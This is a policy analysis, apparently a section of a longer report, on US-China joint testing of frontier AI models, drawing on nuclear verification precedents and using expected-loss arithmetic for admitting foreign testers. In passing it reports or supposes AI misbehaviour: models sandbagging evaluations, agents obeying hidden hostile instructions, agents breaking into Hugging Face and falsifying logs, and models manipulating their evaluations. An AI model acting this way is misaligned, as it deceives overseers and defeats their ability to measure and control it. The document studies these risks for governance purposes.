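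The exchanges are the best evidence that the habits formed in 1988 lasted, because some of the same people ran them. But Russia admitted the Americans partly because it could not afford to protect its nuclear material, and the Americans paid. China's AI institutes are not short of money in that way.

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories began their own exchange in 1994 and kept it to unclassified subjects, such as monitoring a test ban and protecting nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated a protection system for such material at an institute near Beijing. In May 1999, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads and describing the laboratories' foreign visitors as a security weakness. The exchange then stopped, though it might have stopped anyway, because American aircraft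 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that same month.

The evidence was more mixed than the Cox Report suggested. An American intelligence review that April concluded that Chinese spying had obtained classified warhead information and probably sped up China's weapons programme, but could not determine by how much. The W-88 warhead information that most alarmed investigators appeared in a Chinese document dated 1988, six years before the official exchange began. The Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee spent nine months in jail but was never charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling files, and the judge apologised. Scholars at Stanford University also criticised the Cox Report for errors and unsupported claims.

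An accusation of theft ended the exchange, although nobody had shown that the theft happened through it. Joint work on nuclear security recovered only slowly, and a training centre that the United States helped to equip opened in Beijing in 2016. An AI exchange would be just as vulnerable to an accusation after the next theft from an American laboratory, whoever committed it. Keeping a modest exchange of methods separate from any test of an unreleased model would at least stop a leak in one from discrediting the other.

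### A yes-or-no measurement

Some measurements reveal too much even when the host wants to cooperate. In July 1989, American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a nuclear missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The detector identified the uranium and plutonium in the warhead. A specialist can infer something about how a warhead is built from a full record of its gamma rays, so governments are reluctant to allow these measurements routinely.

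An information barrier is the standard answer. It is a device or procedure that gives the inspector the agreed answer and hides the data behind it. Suppose two governments agree that a sealed container passes if it holds at least 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, and that plutonium counts as weapons-grade if it has no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. The measurement would go like this:

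1. A gamma-ray detector inside a closed cabinet compares the two isotopes and finds a ratio of 0.06.
2. A neutron detector counts the neutrons from plutonium-240, which gives off about 1,000 per gram each second. After subtracting neutrons from other sources, it finds 180,000 a second, which means 180 grams.
3. The electronics divide 180 grams by 0.06 to get 3,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of 3.18 kilograms.
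4. Both results pass, so a green lamp lights and the cabinet erases its readings.

Russian and American specialists built a device that checks a container of plutonium against two thresholds and shows the inspector only whether it passed. They demonstrated it in the weapons city of Sarov in 2009. A container with 2.1 kilograms of plutonium would light the same lamp as one with 4 kilograms of the same plutonium.

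The lamp is only useful if both sides trust the cabinet. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector worries that the host has wired the lamp to turn green every time. The two sides can design the cabinet together from simple parts and test it on open samples, such as a 1-kilogram sample that should fail and a 3-kilogram sample that should pass. They can also build several copies and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart. If the host has rigged five cabinets out of ten, an inspector who takes apart three has an 11 in 12 chance of finding at least one rigged cabinet.

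The thresholds must also stay fixed, because an inspector who could reset the mass threshold and repeat the measurement would need only six yes-or-no answers to narrow an unknown mass between 0 and 6.4 kilograms to within a range of 100 grams.

### How far the comparison reaches

The 1988 experiment succeeded under favourable conditions. The two sides had one quantity to measure, instruments that both could examine, roughly equal arsenals, and leaders who wanted to ratify the treaty. The table compares these conditions with those for joint tests of frontier models.

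| Condition | Nuclear explosions in 1988 | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Yield in kilotons, with a limit already in a treaty | No agreed quantity and no limit |
| What the visitors take home | A number, some rock samples and survey data | Scores and memories, plus any logs the host allows |
| Instruments | Cables and recorders that the host could watch going in | Test questions, some of them hazardous, and software that may hide functions |
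| Balance | About 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1990 | Chinese models perhaps four to eight months behind |
| Owner of the thing measured | The government | Usually a private company |
| Political aim | Ratifying two signed treaties | A dialogue that has not yet agreed on what an incident is |

The second row matters most at levels 4 and 5. A Soviet physicist who knew the yield of an American bomb could not use that number to build one. But a model's answers are much of what the company sells, and a rival can train its own model on them. The scientists' cooperation in Nevada is therefore weak support for letting foreign testers question an unreleased model freely.

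An information barrier could in principle restore the comparison. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing anything else. An American company might load a model, and a Chinese institute a set of hacking tasks, into a sealed machine that reports only whether the model solved more than 20 of 41. Neither would see the other's material. But a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the scoring mistake in the Network's mathematics test. Unlike plutonium, a model might also deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging), and nobody would see the answers that could expose it.

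The first row of the table raises a different difficulty. Americans and Russians argued about the accuracy of a yield estimate, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. A hacking score depends on the choice of tasks and on how testers elicit the model's abilities, so two honest institutes can disagree about what is being measured. The nearest equivalent to yield is the computing power used in training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, argues for checking it because frontier training requires enormous amounts, the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and activity on that scale is detectable.

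But a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, while the ability that a given amount of computing produces grows as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same ability every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would after three years allow models as capable as those that had taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which they never had to do with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

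Private companies own frontier AI models, so joint testing would involve a party that the nuclear precedents mostly lacked. Reagan could invite the Soviets to measure a nuclear test in Nevada because the government owned the bomb, but a president would need a company's cooperation to offer its model or data centre. A check on computing requires less of the company than a test of its model.

### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

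Most recent proposals therefore start with the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most ambitious. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to verify those limits, and ban some research. The technical reasoning is coherent, but no government has adopted anything like it.

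*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study from 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms will improve fast.

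| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with the same proviso | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
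| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Only the row on data centres would matter for slowing frontier development. In one scheme in the study, states would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by all of them, to check the computations without exposing private data. This is an information barrier on an industrial scale. Harack and colleagues think it could work within a few years, but the equipment would first have to be available in quantity, and engineers from rival states would have to be satisfied that it did only what its makers claimed.

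*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a newer paper with authors from both countries, proposes turning broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

A company's claim that it trained no model above the agreed size last year could be checked in three ways. Oversight would mean people examining the company's records and questioning its staff. A proof would be mathematical evidence that a declared computation took place as described, which outsiders could check without seeing the data or the model. Verification through infrastructure would use meters, seals or security features in chips and data centres to report how much computing took place.

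Oversight is the closest to practical use, because accountants and safety inspectors already do similar work, though a company can mislead visitors by choosing what they see. Cryptographic proofs work well for small computations, but proving an entire frontier training run still takes far too much computation. Chip meters and seals are mostly designs and prototypes that no hostile engineer has seriously attacked. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. The paper has Chinese co-authors, which makes it a useful sign of interest, but it binds neither government.

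Demand for these tools has grown in the United States. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that month calling for similar capacity. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. That would give the Network's members, and possibly a Chinese partner, a job quite different from scoring models.

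### Practice without a treaty

Sceptics reply that this practice is of little use until there is something to verify. The scientists of 1988 knew what to measure and what limit it had to stay under because the treaty specified both. Testers who compare an open-weight model's safeguards in Mandarin will get better at comparing safeguards, but no treaty under discussion would limit those, so the sceptics doubt that the skill would carry over to counting chips or reading a data centre's logs.

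Early test-ban history partly supports them, because agreement among experts did not create the political will for a deal on inspections. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a worldwide monitoring network, with no treaty yet in place. Politicians then argued about inspections for five years. By early 1963, Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. According to War on the Rocks, the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

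The strongest counterexample came from outside government. In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began installing seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. No treaty called for the visit, and according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military strongly opposed it. But the visit showed that Moscow would accept American instruments deep inside its territory, and more stations followed. Meanwhile, the White House rejected a proposal for a government-run network, even as it complained that seismologists had no data from the Soviet Union. The comprehensive test ban signed in 1996 relies heavily on seismic stations for monitoring, although it has still not entered into force.

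The stations were useful before any treaty required them because they measured something that a future ban would forbid. Joint evaluations of models mostly don't do this, but a joint measurement of computing would. It would also reveal fewer secrets, since Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as less risky to share than evaluations.

In a small version, an American and a Chinese institute might each train an unimportant open model on public data, using 64 rented chips for 30 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the run would use about 6.6 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,500 of the 10²⁶ operations that the United States once used as its threshold for controlling model weights. Visitors from the other institute would estimate the total from chip counts, electricity meters and logs, and the host would then open a sealed statement of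 the true figure. In a second run, the host would secretly divert a quarter of the chips to another job, and the visitors would try to detect this.

Through joint AI testing, the two sides would learn which records they could trust and how an honest host might look dishonest. They would also need to decide before the first test how large an error they could accept. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two because they judged that any Soviet violation hidden by that margin would have little military importance. The Reagan administration faced the same margin of error but declared the Threshold Test Ban Treaty unverifiable.

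## Deciding three sample requests

A request fails if the law forbids the test or the developer refuses to supply the model, whatever the benefits of testing. Otherwise, an official has to weigh the remaining factors together, mainly what the Chinese testers would add, how much more likely a leak would become if they took part, and how much harm a leak would do.

### The rule

The official should admit the testers if *B* > Δ*p* × *L*, where *B* is the added benefit, Δ*p* is the increase in the probability of a leak, and *L* is the loss a leak would cause. Benefit and loss can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

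The numbers in this section are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose the benefit of admitting the testers is 10 and the loss from a leak is 200. The official can then accept an added leak probability of up to 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. If escorts and sealed machines keep it to 3%, the expected loss is 6, so the official admits the testers. If it is 8%, the expected loss is 16, which exceeds the benefit, so the official turns them away.

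All three quantities compare admission with what would happen without it. Beijing may learn the same things without sending anyone. It could steal the weights, for example, which Wiblin thinks possible (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Suppose the chance that Beijing learns these things is 30% without admission and 36% with it. The expected loss from admission is then 6% of 200, or 12, slightly more than the benefit. An official who multiplied 36% by 200 would get 72 and think the request hopeless.

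The benefit should be judged the same way. Faults that Singapore's testers would have found anyway don't count toward it, and the loss of any access that developers withdraw in protest has to be subtracted.

Beijing can obtain whatever state employees remember, so the official should put the probability of that part of the loss close to 100% and ask only how much the knowledge is worth. For transcripts that stay on the developer's machines, a few per cent may be a fair guess.

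### When the model will soon be public

Suppose the loss is 200 if the model stays private until Chinese developers catch up, which takes about 36 weeks if they are eight months behind. Of this, 20 comes from things that a release never reveals, such as hidden reasoning. The other 180 is proportional to the time left before release, so with *w* weeks to go, the loss is 20 + 5*w*.

| Weeks until release | Loss from a leak | Break-even added probability, for a benefit of 10 |
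|---|---|---|
| 36 | 200 | 5% |
| 12 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 30 | 33% |
| 4, with a 10% chance that the model never comes out | 56 | 18% |

The four-week row is the most realistic, since the June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. The last row is based on Washington's order that same month, which took two Anthropic models off the market. A one-in-ten chance of a repeat adds 16 to the expected loss.

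Assuming a steady decline probably understates the loss in the applicant's favor, because attackers gain most in the first weeks, before defenders have adapted. If half of the 180 fell in those four weeks, the loss would be 110 and the break-even probability only 9%. For anything customers never see, such as how the model behaves without its refusals, the loss stays near 200 regardless of the launch date.

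### A joint test of open-weight models

Suppose CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank, asks UK AISI to jointly test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a recent American open-weight model. They would check whether the models' safeguards hold in Mandarin and English, and whether agents obey hostile instructions hidden in their work. Each institute would run both models on its own computers, and the two would then exchange code and logs. This is a level 2 request, and it leaves out hacking and weapons.

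CAICT is a good choice of tester because it can take a finding back to the companies through the industry alliance it helps lead. If the applicant replaced it with BAAI, the listed Beijing academy, the partners would need an American licence for any unpublished code of American origin.

The Chinese testers will certainly take home some skill in prompting and grading, but much of that is already in print, and the weights are public. If the skill is worth 1 to Beijing and the test is worth 3 to Britain, the official should admit them even though this leak is certain.

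Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites a notice of 27 October saying that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and services from their systems. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, and it is unclear whether downloaded weights count as a product, so American testers would want a written legal answer before working with a DeepSeek model. The reported order names only DeepSeek, so GLM-5.2 avoids this problem. But its developer, Z.ai, is on the Entity List, so the partners should publish their code before sending the company any technical detail.

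Britain also signed November's Pax Silica declaration, a pledge to its allies against the theft of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists five other members of the Network as signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. This test does not conflict with the pledge, because a model that anyone may download cannot be stolen. A host that showed Chinese testers an unreleased model would find it harder to justify doing so under the pledge.

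The developers have already published the weights, so the institutes don't need their consent, but the institutes should tell them and share the findings early. The two sides benefit about equally. Each gets the other's code and logs, and Britain also gets graders who live under Chinese law.

Other partners could do part of this work, as Canada's institute did in Cantonese. But a Canadian result would not give a Chinese ministry a share in a finding about a Chinese model, which is the main reason to invite CAICT. London is the better host on funding. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the American centre's annual budget at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost $90 million. Britain should accept the request because, at the leakage step, so little remains that could leak.

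If CAICT later asked to add hacking tasks, the answer to that part would be no. The rest of the test could go ahead.

### A pre-release test with safeguards on

Suppose that, as a follow-up to the bilateral dialogue, Beijing asks for two evaluators from Shanghai AI Laboratory to join a two-week British test of an American company's next model. The model is due out in four weeks, and its safeguards will stay on during the test.

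The testers are competent, but their employer exists mainly to support China's AI industry. The company would object to them more than to staff from CAICT.

The estimated harm from leakage is close to the benefit. The table above gives a leak four weeks before release a harm of 40. Suppose 8 of that comes from what the evaluators will remember, which is the scores, the date and any jailbreak that worked. This information is almost certain to reach Beijing if it asks. The other 32 depends on transcripts that stay with the developer. If these have a 10% chance of leaking, they add 3.2, for a total expected harm of 11.2 against a benefit of 10. A small change in any of these guesses would reverse the result.

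However, the benefit of 10 comes from comparing the test with doing nothing. The same two evaluators could do better than nothing by running the same tasks through an ordinary account on launch day. If that kept 6 of the 10, the four weeks of early access would add only 4, and the expected loss would be nearly three times that gain.

American law probably requires no licence, but Commerce could stop the test with another letter. The Shanghai visitors' test might also clash with classified tests that American officials are running on the model in the same weeks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the June order sets up a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models Washington reviews before release.

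The developer would almost certainly refuse. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies could not settle terms for testing products already on sale, a Chinese state laboratory has little chance of being allowed to test an unreleased one.

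Shanghai AI Laboratory also could not promise much in return, because it has no authority over Chinese companies. A matching offer would have to come from a body such as the CAC or the state planning commission. Both have sent representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the strongest models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, apparently a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's commentary.

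The official should refuse and offer the launch-day test instead. The request cannot go ahead without the developer's consent, and even if a company did agree, the launch-day alternative would still be a good reason to say no. A British test of a Chinese model shortly before its weights come out is also worth offering. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Washington exempts Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary review, so the British test would cover something that no American pre-release check does.

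### A safeguards-off test in cyber or biology

Finally, suppose the applicants want the same unreleased model with its refusals removed, to measure how well it attacks networks or helps with dangerous pathogens. The cyber and biology parts of this request need separate answers.

For cyber, the Chinese specialists best able to judge the results work in or near bodies such as CNCERT, which deal with software flaws for the state. Suppose again a 30% chance that Beijing would learn the same things without the visit. The visit raises that chance by about 70 percentage points, to close to 100%, so the expected harm is about 140 (70% of 200). The benefit is 10, so admission would break even only if the official were 95% sure that Beijing would have the information anyway. Launching four weeks later doesn't help, because customers never get this version.

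The loss in biology is probably smaller, since China has its own weapons scientists. Even if it is 40, the expected loss is 28, nearly three times the benefit.

The law supports the same conclusion. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret environment. No host could admit a Chinese official to those tests. A biology test need not be classified, but answers about producing a listed pathogen might count as controlled technology. Developers would refuse this request even more firmly than a request to test models with the safeguards on. UK AISI could lose its existing access by pressing them, and China has little to offer in return.

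A better way to work on these hazards is to compare risk categories and warning thresholds, which is level 1 work. While Asia Society considers cyber particularly sensitive, it suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most tractable early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants these capabilities to spread to third parties. Its argument supports that kind of comparison, but not showing anyone a model that answers the questions.

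In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Comparing safety and capability gains in this way is a useful test for what to share. One candidate is the filter for dangerous nuclear questions that Anthropic built with the American nuclear agency. Other developers are already learning the filter's method through an industry body. Before sharing it, officials would have to check that the method does not reveal which questions matter.

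A briefing on past accidents would require even less, because it needs no access to a model. VOA reported that in July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the talks with a technical account of that incident and take questions from the Chinese side. Both governments would learn something about loss of control.

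An official should refuse both halves of the request because of leakage. The developer probably wouldn't have consented either, but the official should not leave the refusal to the company, because a president could one day press a developer into agreeing, and the 140 would be just as large.

### Where the published positions fall

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces risk at home for its own reasons, and the two share approaches to testing without assuming trust or waiting for binding agreements. He expects dialogue to show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, a more modest aim than checking what it does. If technical exchange looks too risky, he would discuss general approaches instead. The open-weight test goes somewhat further than he does but follows the same logic. His argument does not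 require access to an unreleased model.

A second group wants the United States and China to verify limits on AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification central to their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants both governments to agree on early warning signs, such as a jump in computing use or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and to slow down if they appear. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and leave the cheater worse off. She points out that evaluators placed inside a company solve a problem within that company, not one between rival states.

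Supporters of verification have good reason not to spend effort on the pre-release request, because Beijing could not learn from two weeks with one company's model whether another company was training in secret. The open-weight test suits them better than it first looks, because testers can use public models to practise spotting one of Wagman's warning signs, that models try harder to manipulate their evaluations.

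VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear, partly because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Events since then fit his view fairly well. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump called minimal safeguards a positive thing but, when asked what they would include, said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. If McGuire's forecast is right, Washington might object even to the open-weight test, though the test would be just as worthwhile.

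Chinese officials complain of exclusive groupings, and Zeng Yi's report for the World Internet Conference called for shared testing platforms under the UN. The most direct call came in a post by the state broadcaster around the start of September. The Center for American Progress quotes the post as proposing "joint testing and possible regulation" of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". As principles for the talks, the post said that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits.

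Read literally, the post is a request for joint work on the most dangerous abilities, which the rule rejects most firmly. But a post is not an application, and the phrase could also mean that each side tests its own models against a common list. The Center for American Progress wants a working group to find out what Beijing means, and Washington to coordinate with allies before it seriously considers any joint mechanism. An official in London could first ask which models the post's writers had in mind and who would supply them.

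| Position | Open-weight test | Pre-release, safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Fits | Not needed | Fails his test of safety against capability |
| Verification (Scher and colleagues, Wagman) | Modest practice | Does not answer their question | Agreed warning signs would serve better |
| Near the limit (McGuire) | Perhaps possible | Out of reach | Out of reach |
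| State broadcaster's post | Probably less than it wants | Unclear | Closest to its wording |

### Conditions to write into an admission

The terms below suit the open-weight test. An admission to an unreleased model would need the developer's own contract as well.

- The agreement covers one exercise and names the exact model files, the subjects and an end date. Neither side may describe it as membership of the Network or as approval of the other's wider work.
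- Each tester appears by name with every post she holds, a Chinese ministry signs alongside her employer, and the host can refuse a replacement.
- Methods for drawing out attack or weapons abilities stay out, as do hazardous test questions.
- Both institutes hand over code and logs for the same runs on the same day.
- Chinese authorities clear the list of permitted outputs, and American lawyers clear any code of American origin, before the first run.
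- The partners name who reports a flaw that a model finds in someone else's product.
- Either side may publish the full results after 60 days, including any disagreement, without the other's permission.
- Either side may stop at any time without giving a reason.
- Chip controls and trade are not part of the bargain.

The publication term protects partners if either the US or the Chinese government holds back results. Asia Society cites reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its model evaluations. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so any pause was short or partial, but the US government could still delay a finished result from joint testing.

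A clause requiring each side to delete the other's material if the test ends early would be harmless but nearly useless, because nobody can check that the material was deleted. The partners should therefore exchange only material they could accept the other side keeping.

### Warning signs

The exercise should end at once if a visiting tester asks hosts about colleagues, passwords or unreleased models, if a test machine contacts an address that neither side declared, or if passages from the unpublished logs turn up in the answers of a commercial Chinese model. Sheehan would also walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety work for looser chip controls, because half-hearted safety work done as a concession doesn't work.

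Other signs justify pausing to ask for an explanation, since each has a plausible innocent cause. The Chinese side may send its logs late or with gaps while still requesting the host's. The list of visitors may change just before a visit. A Chinese ministry may refuse to release an output that it had already cleared. The host should also watch whether its own developers begin to send UK AISI less, and if they do, officials should find out whether the exercise is the reason.

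The slowest way for the exercise to fail is for meetings to replace testing. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and that governments can drop them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. A sensible limit is to end the exercise if two agreed dates pass without a run. An abrupt Chinese withdrawal would at least give Western governments some information, since the same article notes that a departure from expectations built up this way can serve as early warning.

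### Common errors

A clean record is weak evidence of safety, though officials may read it as proof. Suppose the chance that an exercise leaked is 10%, and the host would notice a leak only one time in five. If nobody notices anything for a year, the chance that it leaked is still 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8%. An applicant who cites a quiet year at level 2 as a reason for access at level 4 is therefore offering very little evidence.

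Officials can also make the mistake of renewing a joint test because the first run was worthwhile. The partners learn most from the first run, but the risk stays the same each time. If the benefit starts at 10 and halves with every run, and each run carries a 3% chance of losing 200, the expected loss is 6 per run. The first run is then worth doing, but the second, with a benefit of 5, is not. Officials should therefore judge each renewal separately and, if possible, use it to test a new model or subject.

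The arithmetic can't decide every request, because the benefit and loss are uncertain. If the benefit could be from 5 to 20 and the loss from 100 to 400, the break-even probability runs from 1.25% to 20%. When the estimated probability falls inside that range, the official should look to the developer, the law or a less risky alternative. The estimate for the cyber test without safeguards is 70%, far above the range.

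The diplomatic calendar can distort a decision more than any of these. Leaders who need something to announce at a summit may want to present admission as a gift. Withdrawing it later would then be an insult, so an institute that agreed for that reason will find it hard to act on the warning signs it sees. It is safer for the institutes to agree the exercise between themselves when no summit is near, and to announce it when they have results.
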